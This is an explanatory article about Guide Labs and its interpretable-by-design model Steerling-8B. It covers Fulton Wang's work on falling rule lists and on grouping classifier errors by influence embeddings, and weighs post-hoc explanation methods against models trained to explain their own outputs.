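# Fulton Wang and Guide Labs' case for interpretable-by-design foundation models

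## Who founded Guide Labs, and why

Guide Labs is a San Francisco company that trains language models whose outputs a user can trace to parts of the prompt, to named topics and ideas, and to similar text in the training data. It was founded in 2023 and has a team of nine, according to *Guide Labs*, its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Its model Steerling-8B has about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Most foundation models are black boxes, meaning that an engineer with access can inspect every parameter and still not know why the model gave one answer and not another.

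Suppose a bank uses a model to reject a loan application, and the applicant asks why. The bank could compute a post-hoc explanation, which is made after training for a model that wasn't trained to support it. For example, an analyst might blank out the applicant's income, rerun the model and report how much the score changed. But the model may never have been trained on an application with no income listed. The new score could then reflect how the model handles unfamiliar input, and reveal little about how income affected the original decision.

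To get a model that is interpretable by design, the bank would have to start earlier, in training. It could build the model to compute each score as a sum of labelled parts. For one applicant, these might be +1.5 for income, −2.0 for missed payments, −0.3 for a short time in the job, and −0.2 for whatever the labels do not cover. The total is −1.0, and the model refuses anyone below zero. Without the missed payments, the total must rise to +1.0, an approval, because the model computes the score by adding these parts. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly predicts a change like this one.

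A component's label can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a component labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The number attached to the component would still predict the effect of removing it, but the label would mislead a loan officer checking for discrimination.

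### Wang, Adebayo and the question of who founded the company

Fulton Wang began by working on models that are interpretable by design. In his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Addressing two issues in machine learning*, Wang (2018) introduced a classifier made of an ordered list of rules. His adviser was Cynthia Rudin, a prominent opponent of relying on post-hoc explanations for consequential decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that explaining black boxes in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, instead of building interpretable models, would entrench bad practice and could do catastrophic harm.

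Wang was Rudin's student but did not fully share her position. In *Thesis Summary* (2018), he gave a practical reason for his work: people are more likely to trust and use a model they understand. He planned to work on more models that explain their own decisions, and also on post-hoc explanations of black boxes. He then went into industry research at Meta, where he mentored a doctoral intern in interpretable machine learning. In December 2023, Wang and Julius Adebayo, as equal first authors, published *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* with colleagues. The paper describes a way to trace groups of errors to training data.

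Adebayo, by contrast, came to the subject by studying models that already existed. On his personal site he lists a degree in mechanical engineering, a master's from MIT in computer science and technology policy, a job as a research engineer at Fast Forward Labs and a residency at Google. His early papers include one on a method for diagnosing bias in black-box models (2016) and a law-journal article on credit scoring, written with Mikella Hurley (2017). He finished his MIT doctorate under Hal Abelson in 2022, then spent 2022 and 2023 as a postdoctoral researcher at Prescient Design, a group within the biotechnology company Genentech. He and Aya Abdelsalam Ismail share first authorship of *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (2024), which describes generative models that route their output through concepts a person can recognise. Steerling-8B builds on that idea.

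It is hard to establish whether Wang co-founded Guide Labs. Adebayo calls himself a "cofounder", and MIT News also calls him one, which implies at least one other. Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs*, a report on the company's funding, names only Adebayo, while other press coverage in 2026 names both him and Ismail. Y Combinator lists Adebayo as the only active founder, which does not rule out founders who are no longer active. The company's launch text of 27 March 2024, Y Combinator's *Guide Labs* (2024), is the source closest in time to the founding. It mentions "interpretability researchers and engineers" but names nobody.

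Guide Labs' team page includes the 2023 paper on error discovery in the team's previous work, but Adebayo's authorship alone would be enough to put it there. The technical report of August 2026 lists nine authors, and Wang is not one of them. Taken together, the documents establish that Wang and Adebayo collaborated closely in the year the company began, but they don't show whether Wang was a founder. They also give no grounds for attributing the company's later statements to him.

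Guide Labs announced a $9.3 million seed round led by the venture firm Initialized Capital. Tectonic Ventures, Lombard Street Ventures, Pioneer Fund, Y Combinator, E14 Fund and several individual investors also took part. Pulse 2.0 reported the round in December 2025, rounding it to $9 million.

### Adebayo's tests of explanations

The company's rationale relies heavily on experiments that Adebayo ran before it existed. The best known are in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which he wrote with five co-authors. A saliency map is a heat map over an image that shows which pixels most affected a classifier's output. The team replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that explained the model should change. They also compared models trained on correct labels with models trained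 on shuffled ones.

Maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed when the weights did, but maps from plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM did change, so they passed the test.

The company's founding essay, *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), is harsher. Adebayo randomises only the last layer of an image model and shows that the maps from fifteen methods still look plausible to a person. This is a good reason not to judge the maps by eye. But the test is weaker than randomising every layer, because the earlier layers keep what they learned about edges and shapes. A map that still outlines the object is therefore less surprising than it sounds.

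Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task had confounded the 2018 results, so the experiment did not fully support its conclusion. They thought some maps may have stayed the same because of the images in the test rather than because the method ignored the model.

In 2022, Adebayo, with Michael Muelly, Abelson and Been Kim, tested explanations on a more practical task: revealing that a classifier relies on a spurious signal the user does not already suspect, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on every X-ray. The team planted known artefacts in image datasets so that they could be sure which models relied on them. They then tested three kinds of post-hoc explanation: maps of important inputs, scores for concepts, and rankings of influential training examples. The methods were ineffective when the user did not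 know what to look for, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Maps of important inputs also raised false alarms about models that did not use the artefact.

Adebayo's 2022 thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, also reports that the explanations he tested could not identify training examples with wrong labels, and that practitioners struggled to debug models with them. As a remedy, he proposed "model guiding", which adjusts a trained model until it matches an expert's predictions and annotations on a small, carefully checked dataset. Guide Labs, which he went on to start, moved the constraint to the first stage of training, arguing that later adjustment has to rearrange internal structure that has already formed and gives weaker guarantees.

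Both studies concerned image classifiers, so they apply to today's language models only by analogy. To close that gap, the company relies on newer evidence about sparse autoencoders. These are secondary networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature will mean something to a person. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which autoencoders with random components matched fully trained ones on standard measures of how well the features detect a given property and how well editing them changes the model's behaviour. Autoencoders that started from different random seeds also produced different sets of features. These results raise the same worry as in 2018 about the tool that now dominates the field, which makes them more important than the saliency map results.

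### Why the company trains explanations in

In its March 2024 launch text, Guide Labs described a problem with existing models but did not explain its cause. Experts in medicine, lending and drug discovery need a reason along with an answer, the company wrote, and existing models do not reliably supply one. It added that a developer who gets a wrong answer does not know which part of the prompt to change, or whether to switch models. The company announced that it had already developed models that solve this problem.

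In its seed announcement, Guide Labs argued that AI companies train their models solely for narrow measures such as next-word prediction, which by default produces models whose explanations have nothing to do with how they reached their outputs. The essay and the technical report develop this claim into a full argument.

Training changes a model's parameters so that its predictions improve, and nothing else counts. One setting of the parameters might keep "income" in a single tidy place inside the model, and another might smear it across a thousand places. If they predict equally well, training has no reason to prefer the tidy one. Yet each post-hoc method needs the model to have some particular kind of order:

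- A probe is a small classifier that looks for a concept in the model's internal state. A successful probe proves that the information is present, and the model may still ignore it.
- Blanking out an input gives a meaningful result only if the model responds sensibly to missing inputs.
- A gradient measures the effect of a minute change to an input, while the person asking usually wants to know what would happen if the input were gone.
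- A written chain of reasoning explains an answer only if the text matches the computation that produced it.

Ordinary training does not require any of these things, so a post-hoc explanation may be true, but its reader has no assurance that it is. Guide Labs builds these requirements into training by labeling concepts in the data, routing predictions through those concepts, and hiding parts of the input so that inputs with missing parts are not new to the model.

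The essay cites a study by Vafa and colleagues as evidence that models that predict well may still be disordered internally. A model trained on Manhattan taxi rides gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map the researchers recovered from it had impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. The study shows that a model can be accurate without being internally coherent, but not that this is usually the case.

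That distinction matters because Guide Labs has stated its conclusion in a stronger and a more careful form. In the essay, Adebayo likens post-hoc interpretability to reading tea leaves and calls the hope that ordinary training yields cleanly organised models simply false. In the technical report, Madsen and colleagues write that each post-hoc method "can in principle succeed" but object that standard practice does not guarantee it. The argument supports the more careful form. Ordinary training doesn't require models to be cleanly organised, but showing that they aren't would require looking inside them.

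The report also makes an objection that would hold even if post-hoc explanations were perfectly faithful. Two equally accurate models can work differently inside and so give contradictory explanations of the same case. In the loan example, one model might reject the applicant over income and the other over missed payments. Each explanation could be true of its own model, so the reason given to the applicant would depend on which model the bank happened to train. Madsen and colleagues respond by fixing the form of the explanation in advance. Every model their procedure can produce shares the same library of concepts, the same way of representing a missing input and the same rule for adding up contributions.

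This makes explanations from different training runs comparable, which is useful, but it may not make them agree. The parameters still differ from run to run, so two such models could use the same list of concepts but assign quite different weights to income.

### The reply from researchers who study finished models

The most direct challenge is to the premise that training a model only to predict leaves its internals disordered. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the view that neural networks are tangled black boxes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that in October 2026 he reversed his position and argued, in connection with an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, that most neurons are readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this. The following month, van Rooyen's *AI's black box may not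 be so black after all* (2026) covered a similar claim and reported that South African experts were unwilling to accept the findings without verification.

If Cammarata is right, the essay's strong claim is wrong, since ordinary training would produce much of the order that Guide Labs works to build in. The careful claim would still hold, because someone who can tell what a neuron represents can't necessarily predict its role in a given answer, and a model can contain information without using it.

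The other, practical reply is that post-hoc methods work on the models people already have. The developer of a leading model can study it without retraining it, whereas Guide Labs' approach requires training a new one, and its own has eight billion parameters. Banks have adopted post-hoc methods too. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained model's internal workings. Goodfire offers customers a platform for drawing insights from models, improving their behaviour and monitoring them in use. Even Madsen and colleagues grant that sparse autoencoders have produced "striking results" inside large models, including features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and safety-relevant behaviour.

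Guide Labs can accept all of this, because a method can be useful without guaranteeing each explanation it gives. A bank can check a monitor against what the model later does, and keep it if it catches enough problems. A letter telling one applicant why the bank refused her is harder to check that way, and Guide Labs' argument is strongest for cases like hers. The two approaches are also less distinct than the essay suggests, since Goodfire now lists "interpretable training pipelines" among the uses of its platform.

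## Wang's research on rule lists and on tracing errors to training data

Wang has worked on both interpretable models and methods for explaining models after training. As a PhD student, he built classifiers simple enough for a doctor to read in full. Later, at Meta, he helped develop a tool for finding out why an ordinary trained classifier makes its mistakes.

### The falling rule list

In *Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2015) designed a classifier for decisions such as which discharged patients a hospital should phone first to keep them from coming back. The classifier is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the predicted risk never rises from one rule to the next. They built the list below from the records of about 8,000 patients at a major US hospital to predict who would return within 30 days.

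| | Condition | Risk of readmission | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| If | bed sores and missed appointments | 33.3% | 770 |
| else if | needs palliative care and is confined to bed | 28.4% | 278 |
| else if | frail or neglected, and missed appointments | 24.6% | 337 |
| else if | bed sores | 19.8% | 308 |
| else if | suicidal or violent thoughts, and missed appointments | 18.2% | 291 |
| else if | confined to bed | 13.8% | 477 |
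| else if | missed appointments | 6.0% | 1,127 |
| else if | mood problems | 4.5% | 1,325 |
| else | | 0.9% | 3,031 |

A patient's risk comes from the first rule that fits. Suppose a woman has bed sores, is confined to bed and has mood problems, but has kept all her appointments and does not need palliative care. The top three rules don't apply to her, because each requires either a missed appointment or palliative care. The first rule that applies requires only bed sores and puts her risk at 19.8%, regardless of the rules below it. If she had missed an appointment, the top rule would have put her risk at 33.3%.

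The list is easy to read, but its percentages are easy to misread. The 13.8% beside "confined to bed" is the risk only for bedridden patients to whom the five rules above it did not apply. The order is the main benefit for a doctor with little time, because by the list's own figures the top five rules cover a quarter of the patients and about seven in ten readmissions.

To build a list, Wang and Rudin first used the FPGrowth algorithm to collect candidate rules from the hospital's 33 features. They kept every condition, and every pair of conditions, that held for at least 5% of patients. This left 103 candidates, enough for almost ten quadrillion different lists of eight rules.

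They chose among lists by Bayesian inference. Each list has a prior probability, set before anyone looks at the outcomes, which then goes up or down according to how well the list fits them. The prior favours lists of about eight rules, a number the user can change. It also enforces the falling order, by building the risks from the bottom of the list upwards. Patients who fit no rule have odds of readmission $K$, and each step up the list multiplies the odds by a factor $\gamma$ of at least 1. With $L$ rules, numbered from 0 at the top, the odds for rule $l$ are

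$$\text{odds}_l = K \, \gamma_l \, \gamma_{l+1} \cdots \gamma_{L-1}, \qquad \text{every } \gamma \ge 1.$$

In the list above, the odds are about 0.009 for patients who fit no rule and 0.047 for those with mood problems, so the factor between them is about 5.2. A factor below 1 would make the risk rise from one step of the list to the next. The prior gives such factors a probability of zero, so no amount of data can produce one.

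There are too many possible lists to check them all, so the program searches by making small random changes. At each step it swaps two rules, replaces one, adds one or removes one, then works out the best risks for the new list and compares it with the old one. It always keeps a better list, and sometimes keeps a worse one so that it doesn't get stuck on a list that no single change would improve. The worse the new list is, the less likely the program is to keep it. Ordinary decision-tree methods, by contrast, pick the best first split and never reconsider it. The search took 5,000 steps and less than two minutes, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best list.

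Wang and Rudin measured accuracy on patients held out of training, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who came back has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. They repeated the test on four public datasets.

| Dataset | Falling rule list | Logistic regression | Random forest | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
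|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Spam | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Mammograms | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Cars | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Wang and Rudin concluded that the constraint did not hurt performance on readmissions, and the gap of 0.02 to logistic regression is indeed no larger than the variation between test groups. On the public datasets, it hurt performance more than the figures first suggest. The list ranks 9% of spam and non-spam pairs in the wrong order, three times the 3% for logistic regression. They defend the trade-off by citing a US justice official's remark that an interpretable model that people use is better than a more accurate one on a shelf.

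A strict order can also exclude a list because of chance variation in the data. Chen and Rudin (2018), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, imagine 19 cases, 14 of them positive. Of the 11 cases a rule catches, 8 are positive (73%); of the other 8 cases, 6 are positive (75%). If the list must report the observed rates, it cannot include this rule, although a two-point gap in so few cases is probably noise. The 2015 method could keep the rule by giving both groups the same risk. Chen and Rudin propose a "softly falling" list, which penalises violations of the order instead of banning them.

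### Winning an expert's trust

Wang expected people to trust models they understand. In his thesis summary, he added that a falling order lets users check a list against their own knowledge, which they probably also hold as a rough ranking. He went further with his model of how patients' sexual function recovers after prostate removal, constraining it to match urologists' strong expectation of that recovery "to gain their trust".

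In that model, which Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Recovery Curves With Application to Prostatectomy*, describe in full, three numbers determine each patient's curve. As a share of its level before surgery, function after $t$ months is

$$1 - A - B(1-A)\,e^{-t/C}.$$

$A$ is the permanent loss, $B$ sets the extra loss just after surgery, and $C$ sets how slowly that extra loss fades. With $A = 0.4$ and $B = 0.5$, function drops to 30% of its old level and climbs towards 60%. The model cannot predict a relapse, or a patient who ends up better than before surgery. On 237 patients followed for four years, it was on average about as accurate as separate regressions for each survey date, whose predictions can zigzag from one date to the next.

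But an expert's agreement is evidence for a model only if the model could have produced a result the expert disagreed with. The team built in the assumption that recovery curves are smooth, so a urologist would see an equally convincing curve for a patient heading for a relapse. The rule list does better because, although its falling order is also built in, the data determine which conditions come first. A doctor who finds bed sores at the top therefore learns something from the data.

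An imposed order can still distort what the data show. In *Causal Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2017) ranked groups by treatment effect, the difference that a treatment makes, instead of by risk. They applied the method to US wage data from 1995, with being male as the "treatment". White professionals had the largest estimated gap between men and women, at $5.49 an hour. Matching, a standard method that compares similar men and women, put that gap at $4.01, and Wang and Rudin attribute the list's inflated figures to the ordering constraint. Non-government workers without a college education, who make up about half the sample, rank fifth in the list with a gap of $1.86, but second under matching with a gap of $2.73. Matching also produces only estimates, but anyone who used the list to decide where to act first might reach this group too late.

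None of these papers tested the models on doctors or patients. Wang and Rudin support their claim about trust with earlier work, including a 2001 study by Pazzani and others. Medical experts in that study were more willing to use models that followed the order they expected, though their willingness is not evidence that the models were right.

### Grouping errors by their source in the training data

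In 2018, Wang planned post-hoc work that included connecting explanations of single predictions with explanations of a whole model. His 2023 paper with Adebayo does this for errors. Influence functions could already explain a single prediction through the training data. Wang and colleagues used them to find groups of errors that are "wrong for the same reason", where the reason is the training data that pushed the model towards the mistake.

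Influence is the estimated change in a model's prediction if a training example were removed or reweighted. The team measure the change in the loss, a number that says how wrong the prediction is. Retraining the model once for every training example would be far too expensive, so they use a formula that Koh and Liang derived in 2017:

$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

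Here $z'$ is a training example, $z$ is a test example and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z')$ measures how the loss on $z'$ changes as each parameter changes, which determines how $z'$ influenced the parameters during training. The Hessian $H$ measures the curvature of the training loss, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives the shift in the parameters if $z'$ were removed, and the gradient of the loss on $z$ converts that shift into a change in that loss. A positive score means that the training example helped, while a negative score means that it did harm. The team call the most harmful examples opponents.

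A complete explanation of one test prediction would be a list of scores as long as the training set. To shorten it, Wang and colleagues approximate the Hessian, which for their largest image experiment would have had almost 80 trillion entries. They rely on a method from Schioppa and Sokolov (2022), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, that finds the directions in which the loss curves most steeply without ever writing the matrix out. Keeping 100 directions, they compute an influence embedding for each example:

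$$\mu(z) = \lambda^{-1/2} M^{\top} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The matrix $M$ contains the directions, and $\lambda$ contains the curvature along each. The result is a vector of 100 numbers, and the dot product of two of these vectors, $\mu(z') \cdot \mu(z)$, approximates the influence of one example on the other. Test examples with nearby vectors therefore have similar influence scores across the whole training set. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the test examples' vectors into $K$ groups around central points.

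In an invented example, a bank's model wrongly refuses three applicants, with vectors P = (3, 0), Q = (2.5, 0.5) and R = (0, 3). One training record is a repaid loan that a clerk entered as a default, and its vector is (−1, 0). Another comes from a recession, when many sound borrowers defaulted, and its vector is (0, −1). The clerk's error has influence −3 on P, −2.5 on Q and 0 on R. The recession record has influence 0, −0.5 and −3. K-means with two groups puts P with Q and leaves R alone, although all three refusals look the same to the bank. The sum of P and Q is (5.5, 0.5). Its dot product with the clerk's error is −5.5, which makes that record the group's main opponent. Correcting the record should help P and Q but not R.

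The mathematics also shows why errors end up together. If the calculation uses only the model's last layer and ignores curvature, the similarity of two test examples is

$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p') \; x^{\top}x',$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $x$ the model's internal representation of the input. For a confident correct prediction, $y - p$ is close to zero, so only mistakes have long vectors. Two mistakes are similar when the model confuses the same classes and represents the inputs alike. That is a sensible way to group errors, but it is not quite the same as showing that they share a cause.

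### What the clusters found

The team first tested whether their method, InfEmbed, could find errors planted on purpose. The benchmark dcbench contains 1,235 models with known weaknesses: too few examples of a class, a spurious correlation or wrong labels. The score is the share of the top ten examples in a discovered group that belong to the planted one. InfEmbed beat the previous best method, Domino, in eight of nine combinations of weakness and data type. Its biggest lead was on natural images with a rare class (0.65 to 0.40), and it lost only on wrongly labelled brain-wave recordings (0.81 to 0.90). On a second benchmark, of synthetic images, it found 91% of the planted blind spots, against 85% for the best competing method. However, its false discovery rate, the share of reported blind spots that aren't real, was 15%, against 7%.

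Wang and colleagues then used InfEmbed on ordinary data, where it found 25 groups of images that a classifier labelled correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 69% overall. One group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The opponents all contained clock hands, which look like snakes, so two seemingly unrelated errors may have one source. But the team explain in an appendix that they took these opponents from the test images, reasoning that test and training images are alike. The model did not learn from the test images, so they cannot have caused its errors. The result suggests what kind of picture confuses the model but does not trace the confusion to its training data.

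A news classifier made 475 errors on 7,600 articles, and 438 of them fell into nine groups. One group consisted mostly of stories labelled science and technology that the model had classified as business. These stories covered topics such as Intel's profits, and the team suspect that the labels are wrong and the model is right.

The X-ray experiment is the closest to Adebayo's 2022 tests and used the same kind of planted artefact. The team added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group, mid-puberty, and left the test images unchanged. Each time, the worst group that InfEmbed found consisted of mid-puberty patients, and about 80% of its opponents (the training images most harmful to the model's predictions for that group) were marked images. Training images of the same class should normally help, so this result suggests a problem with those images. It doesn't identify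 the mark as the cause, because every mid-puberty training image had it. A user would still have to look at the images and notice the mark, which is hard with a blur. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the method can only find kinds of error that occur in the test data.

### Captum and the limits of influence estimates

Captum, Meta's interpretability library, now includes the influence calculation, and its code history records part of Wang's contribution. Wang's *add NaiveInfluenceFunction*, a change of about 2,400 lines, added a slow version that computes the full Hessian and can be used to check faster ones. He tested it against linear regression, where the exact answer is known. His notes also describe a faster version, ArnoldiInfluenceFunction, but don't show who submitted it. ArnoldiInfluenceFunction is the 2023 paper's method, according to the paper's code page,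 adebayoj's *Influence Embeddings*. Both versions appeared in Captum 0.8.0, which piwheels' *captum* dates to March 2025.

Captum's older tools avoid the Hessian. TracInCP, available since 2022, uses copies of the model saved at several points in training. At each point it takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's, then adds up the results. The score is positive if learning from one example would also have reduced the loss on the other. Captum recommends the tool for finding mislabelled data, a task at which the explanations in Adebayo's thesis had failed. Captum's *Influential Examples* describes one variant that saves time by using only the last layer and another that stores a vector for every training example so that users can look up influential ones quickly. A simpler tool, SimilarityInfluence, ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal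 activity on them matches its activity on the test example. A closely matching example may have had little effect on the prediction, which matters for Steerling-8B because it retrieves similar training text.

Influence scores are estimates, and large networks often don't meet the assumptions behind them. The formula describes the effect of slightly reducing one example's weight and then retraining until the loss can fall no further. Engineers usually stop training a large network before that point, and retraining one on the same data from a new random start can change its answers. The 2025 release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, state that even the slow version only approximates the effect of removing an example and retraining.

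Both versions can keep only the directions with the highest curvature, which avoids dividing by numbers close to zero. But the formula divides by curvature, so it gives the most weight to the flattest directions, and dropping them can add further error to the score. Users can turn this shortcut off in the slow version.

Large models require further shortcuts. For the news classifier, Wang and colleagues used gradients from two layers with 590,000 parameters, about half a percent of the model. Schioppa and Sokolov scaled to models with several hundred million parameters, far fewer than Steerling-8B's eight billion. The 2023 paper was followed by a separate package from the same team, with a faster version of the paper's method and two alternatives to it.

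The most direct check would be to remove a group's opponents from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the errors go away. The 2023 paper reports no such experiment. The opponents it identifies are plausible causes of the errors, but the paper has not shown that its explanations are faithful.

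## How Steerling-8B explains its outputs, and what it costs

Steerling-8B builds on the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020. Such a model scores an input for concepts that people have named, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. The generative version that Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues published in 2024 added unlabelled concepts to capture information the named ones miss. Steerling-8B has about 135,000 concepts, a quarter of them named before training.

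### Tracing an output to the prompt

Most language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, instead learns to fill in a random share of tokens that have been replaced with a placeholder called a mask. When it writes, it starts with a block of 64 masks and replaces them with tokens.

The mask also lets a user trace an output to words in the prompt. Steerling-8B's input included masks throughout training, so a mask can stand in for a missing word, such as "unemployed" in a loan application. Madsen and colleagues define a word's effect as the change in the output's logit (the score a token gets before the model turns scores into probabilities) when a mask replaces that word. They kept masking prompts during instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, so that a mask would still represent a missing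 word.

In practice, they calculate the effect with a method called integrated gradients. It moves the word's internal representation in small steps along a straight line from the mask to the word, measures how steeply the logit rises at each step, and adds up the results. If only one word moves, the total approximates the effect of masking it. But the usual version moves every word in the prompt at once, and each word's score then depends on the points in between. The model was trained only on the two ends of the line, since no training text contained a token halfway between a mask and "unemployed". Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the line as a path of states the model was trained on.

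### Tracing an output to concepts

Just before Steerling-8B chooses a token, its internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$. An ordinary model passes $h$ straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B has a concept module in between, which splits it into three parts:

$$h = k + u + e.$$

Here $k$ is the sum of the known concepts. Each has a direction $K_i$, itself a list of 4,096 numbers, which the module multiplies by an activation $a_i$ between 0 and 1. The discovered concepts add up to $u$ in the same way, with activations $b_j$ and directions $U_j$, and $e$ is the residual. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of any token $y$ splits along the same lines:

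$$\ell_y = \sum_i a_i\, K_i \cdot W_y \;+\; \sum_j b_j\, U_j \cdot W_y \;+\; e \cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ is the output layer's list of weights for that token. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can contribute to one token.

The following example uses invented numbers and two dimensions instead of 4,096. The text so far is "The applicant missed three", and the token in question is "payments". Its weights are (2, 1) and the state $h$ is (1.5, 1.0), so its logit is 4.0.

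| Part | Activation × direction | Result | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "consumer debt" | 0.8 × (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 × (0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| Residual | what is left of $h$ | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Total | | (1.5, 1.0) | 4.0 |

If a user deletes "consumer debt" and holds the rest fixed, the logit falls by exactly 2.0. But Madsen and colleagues define $e$ as $h - k - u$, so the parts add up to $h$ whatever the concepts are. If the module had given "consumer debt" an activation of 0.1, the concept would contribute 0.25 and the residual 2.55, and the total would still be 4.0. Renaming the concept would not change any of these numbers either.

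Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, condenses the model into 33 lines of code. The program subtracts the concepts from $h$ to get the residual, then adds them back, so in ordinary use the output layer receives the same $h$ as it would without the module. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on how small the residual is and whether the labels are right.

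An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. It passed only $k + u$ to the output layer, so anything the concepts missed was lost. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a 1.5-billion-parameter model using HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text and guessing scores 25%. Accuracy levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual and used training to limit it.

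Training minimises four losses at once:

- The language loss measures how badly the model fills in masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the known concepts' activations with the labels on each passage. A label covers a whole passage, so the concept only has to appear somewhere in it.
- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to match whatever the correctly labelled concepts leave of $h$, which shrinks the residual.
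- The independence loss penalises known and discovered concepts for carrying the same information.

Training also drops the residual at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't depend on it.

The reconstruction loss adjusts only the discovered concepts, which makes them similar to the sparse autoencoders that Guide Labs criticises. In both cases, training fits a set of directions to the model's internal state, and someone has to work out afterwards what each direction means.

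### Finding similar training text

Guide Labs built an index of about 11 billion training passages, each stored as a list of 1,024 numbers, to trace Steerling-8B's outputs to training text. For a given passage of output, its software averages the model's internal state over the passage, converts the average to the index's format with a small neural network, and retrieves the closest training passages.

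Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim training influence", which they consider intractable to calculate for a model this size. Guide Labs was less careful in its launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), where it promised to trace outputs to the training data that drove them.

The method also falls short of the report's own definition, which requires similarity between passages to be measured by Steerling-8B itself. The numbers in the index come from a different, smaller model, so the matches partly depend on how that model measures similarity. Madsen and colleagues tested the search with 1,000 passages taken from the index, and it returned the right passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but the test skipped the conversion from Steerling-8B's state, the step where a mismatch is most likely.

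### How the concepts got their names

The concept loss needs labelled text. Guide Labs found no suitable set of labels, so it built a system called Atlas to make one. The language model Mistral Small tagged 44 million passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags. The company grouped these by meaning into 80,000 clusters, with "missing pet" and "missing dog" in the same cluster, and discarded about 17,000 that Mistral rated incoherent. Mistral named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 topics. Adding short lists of tones, demographic references and alignment-related categories brought the total to 33,732.

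A smaller model trained on these results then labelled the full 1.5 trillion tokens, and Steerling-8B learned from those labels. Mistral rated relevance to the passage on a five-point scale, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. The concepts derived from Mistral's own tags averaged 3.50, while the smaller model's labels on new text averaged 2.94.

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs also asked people to judge the concepts. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of their 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and those written by other annotators 3.50, while names taken from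 similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

Mistral is evidently good at naming a list of words, at least on a sample of one concept in a thousand. But the test did not cover whether the labels were applied to the right passages, or whether the directions Steerling-8B learned match the names.

### How much the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measured the model after each stage of training: pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, mid-training on another 150 billion, and instruction tuning.

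| | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept share of the logit (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Label alignment, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap of known and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

The concept share is the size of the known and discovered contributions divided by the size of all three. In the example above, it is 3.2 out of 4.0, or 0.8. The 0.876 figure counts known and discovered concepts together, so the share that named concepts explain could be much lower. Discovered concepts outnumber known ones three to one.

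The measure also ignores the sign of each contribution. If the known concepts add 3, the discovered ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 1, the concept share is 6 out of 7, even though the concepts cancel out and the residual accounts for the entire logit. Guide Labs ran a more direct check by removing the residual from the trained model, which had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence that the concepts provide most of what the model needs for those tasks.

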